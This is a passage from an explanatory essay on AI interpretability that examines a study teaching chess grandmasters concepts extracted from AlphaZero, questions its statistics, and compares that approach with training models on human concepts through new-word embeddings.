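In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

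All four players improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But each change is a whole number, and any 13 whole numbers with that average and that pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32, if it is calculated across concepts in the usual way. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the roughly seven that the reported figures imply.

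The grandmasters may also have learned a more general lesson from seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, which is to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. They ruled out a similar explanation for the AI students by training some on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

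### Solving a puzzle and stating the concept

Even if the players learned the concepts, they may not have learned to state them. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The players already knew the individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness, and only the combination surprised them. AlphaZero's advantage here may therefore come partly from how it combines human concepts rather than from having alien ones.

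The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the team only taught people concepts that another AI had already learned. That stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, but this isn't the share that is unteachable. The paper links the figure to the rule for choosing a student that didn't yet know the concept, so many of the rejected candidates may have been concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero already knew. The search would also have missed any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction.

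Schut and colleagues chose chess champions as pupils because they expected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could move beyond it. They suspect that other people would need different teaching. A chess champion can recognise a good plan after seeing it, but examples alone might teach much less in a field where no one can do that.

### Changing the model or teaching the people

Human-aligned training needs many simple judgments, which almost anyone can give, and afterwards everyone can use the model with the concepts they already have. Teaching people the model's concepts requires a few people to study hard, and each new user has to learn the concepts too. A new word's embedding also belongs to one model, so when developers replace the model, they may have to retrain the embedding, and people may have to relearn the word's meaning.

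Teaching people the machine's concepts requires less change to the model than giving it human-like ones. Neologism learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the chess study only read AlphaZero's activity, so neither can weaken a useful distinction the model makes. But the model stays as hard to understand as it was, apart from the concepts people manage to learn. After their lessons, the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles. The puzzles were hard by design, but someone relying on the same method to check a machine's decisions would often be unable to predict them.

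Neither approach shows which concept produced a particular decision, so researchers would still have to intervene on the model to find out. Even a person who has learned one of a machine's concepts may think the machine used it in a decision when it used a different one.

Only words that convey human concepts to the model are directly useful for teaching it human values. A new word for "considerate", trained on chosen and rejected answers, would let a user ask for something that English describes loosely. But the word's meaning depends on the examples, so it could come to mean whatever merely looks considerate to the people who chose them.

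The two strategies could work together in the design that places an unconstrained part beside a human-aligned one. Existing words would cover most of what the human-aligned part represents, and specialists could study examples of what the unconstrained part detects. For example, doctors could look at pairs of eye photographs in which the network is most confident about the patient's sex, then try to judge new ones. If they improved, they would have begun to learn a sign they couldn't yet describe, and naming it would help them discuss it. If they didn't, the unconstrained part would stay unexplained, and its users would have only its track record to help them decide how far to trust it.
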